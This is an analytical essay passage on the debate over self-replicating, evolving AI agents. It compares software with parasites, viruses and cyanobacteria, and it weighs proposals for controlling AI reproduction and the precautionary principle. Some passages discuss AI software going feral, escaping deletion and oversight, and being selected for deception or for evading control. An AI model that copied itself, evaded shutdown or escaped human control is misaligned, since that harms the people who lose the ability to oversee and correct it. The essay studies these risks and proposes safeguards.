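These precedents are weaker than they look. Malware has hardly evolved by itself, so we can learn little from its history about software that could. Parasites that destroyed their only hosts died with them, so most of the parasites we can observe are ones that didn't. Boudry also mentions that viruses often become less deadly over time, but selection favours this only if killing the host reduces the spread of the virus. He makes nearly the same point when he corrects an earlier version of his essay to say that viruses are selected for transmission, not for the harm they do.

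An arms race can also be catastrophic without ending in extinction. Smallpox never came close to wiping out humanity, but it killed hundreds of millions of people. Boudry's argument therefore answers predictions of human extinction better than it answers fears of mass death.

Müller and colleagues cite cyanobacteria as a different precedent. These microbes, the first to release large amounts of oxygen, made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life without competing with them in an arms race. Szathmáry's institute likewise warns that an efficient replicator will "sooner or later" take resources that people need to survive. That prediction has no timescale and holds only if nothing else stops the replicator's growth. As long as people supply the electricity and repair the machines, software that ruined human society would also destroy its own means of support. This would eventually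 limit the software, but selection has no foresight, so the limit might come too late to prevent the harm.

### Objections to comparing software with organisms

Boudry draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues in AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* that biological selection acts on whole organisms whose ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, which is why self-preservation is so basic to animals. When developers train an AI system, they select parameters, designs and training procedures, and no system has to stay alive to pass anything on. Many products also consist of dozens of models that each run only for a short task, so it is unclear what would be trying to survive.

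Drexler explains why we shouldn't expect ordinary training to produce an animal's fear of death. His argument doesn't apply to software that people are trying to delete, because the copies that escape deletion are the ones that leave descendants. It also somewhat weakens the comparison with dogs, which Boudry himself uses, since breeders select whole animals too.

In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects such comparisons for another reason. She says she dislikes biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineers have a kind of responsibility for their products that nobody has for true evolution. Saying that an AI "evolved" to manipulate its users can make a company's decision sound like an act of nature.

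Her objection is about responsibility, and it can be correct even if the outcome is predictable from biology. A farmer who overuses antibiotics is partly responsible for the resistant bacteria that selection produces, even though he didn't design them. Similarly, someone who released a self-copying agent would be responsible for its descendants. Neither side denies this, and both want rules for the people who build AI systems.

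### Proposals for controlling reproduction

Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, the kind of release Müller and colleagues most want to prevent. He also thinks it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone wants them to. The two sides mainly disagree about how soon this could happen, and so about how much else needs regulating now.

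Müller and colleagues want much more than a ban. Szathmáry's institute says that central human control over the reproduction of AI systems must remain "absolute and complete". According to The Brighter Side of News, the group's proposals include licences, audits, staged releases, and human approval before a system can deploy or host itself. They also want regular tests that put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. They would treat parts of models as genetic material and record where each part came from, including adapters (small sets of changes added to a model) and merges (which combine the weights of several models).

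Complete control would be hardest to achieve over open-weights models, which Boudry and Friederich consider the greatest danger because anyone can copy and modify them. No authority can approve every copy of a file that people have already downloaded. Boudry and Friederich also warn that imperfect control selects for systems that escape it, although partial control can still work if it removes enough of every variant. An authority that decided which AI systems could exist would also hold a great deal of power, and they list the concentration of power among the risks of advanced AI.

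In a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't enforce it without something to measure. They propose checking a system for five properties:

| Property | Examples |
|---|---|
| Replication | Copying itself or starting new instances without human involvement |
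| Heredity | Prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters that persist in later versions |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools |
| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, popularity, sales, survival or evasion |
| Access to the outside world | Browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures |

The first four are close to the conditions for evolution, and the fifth separates a confined system like Tierra from one that could do damage. The test applies to the whole system around a model. Rana and Singh mention an agent that improves its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run, and a test of the original model would not cover those changes.

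They also want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories, adapters and settings each version inherited. If one version proved dangerous, investigators could find its relatives. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Agents would not be allowed to obtain cloud computers or deploy themselves unsupervised, and developers would have to test in advance that they could shut the agents down.

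These requirements are more practical than absolute control, but Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much. An ordinary chatbot that remembers its users and competes for customers already has some heredity and some selection. The records and signatures would also work only if people cooperated. A criminal wouldn't keep lineage records, and a hijacked television box would run an agent whether or not it was signed. The scheme would therefore be better at preventing companies from accidentally creating feral software than at controlling that software afterwards.

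Müller and colleagues want evolving systems to stay in isolated environments during testing, as Ray's did. The NESS questions whether isolation is enough, because a system prone to deception might seem safe until someone released it.

### How much precaution

Müller and colleagues base their call for immediate regulation on the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that when possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

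Boudry objects that this counts the risks of a technology but not the harm of doing without it. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution, and that several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots even though COVID-19 caused far more of them. He allows that a narrower principle may make sense for catastrophic and irreversible risks. But he doubts that technical experts on AI are the right people to judge whether software will develop goals, which he considers partly a matter for biologists and psychologists. That complaint seems misplaced against Müller and Szathmáry, who are biologists.

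His objection is stronger against preparing for the worst case than against the Rio Declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures. It is also stronger against requiring central approval for every copy and modification of every AI system than against banning the release of self-replicating agents. The ban would do little harm, because few people have a good use for software that nobody can recall. Requiring approval would slow down much useful work, so its supporters need better evidence that the danger is close.

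The two sides also draw different lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic. Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, while AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues said he had misunderstood them. They meant that people already knew every conceivable route by which a new disease could reach humans, and could have restricted those routes with stricter rules.

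Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble. If he is right, rules against particular routes will miss others, which is a reason to check for the general conditions that allow a system to evolve, as Rana and Singh propose, before anyone knows which system will go wrong.
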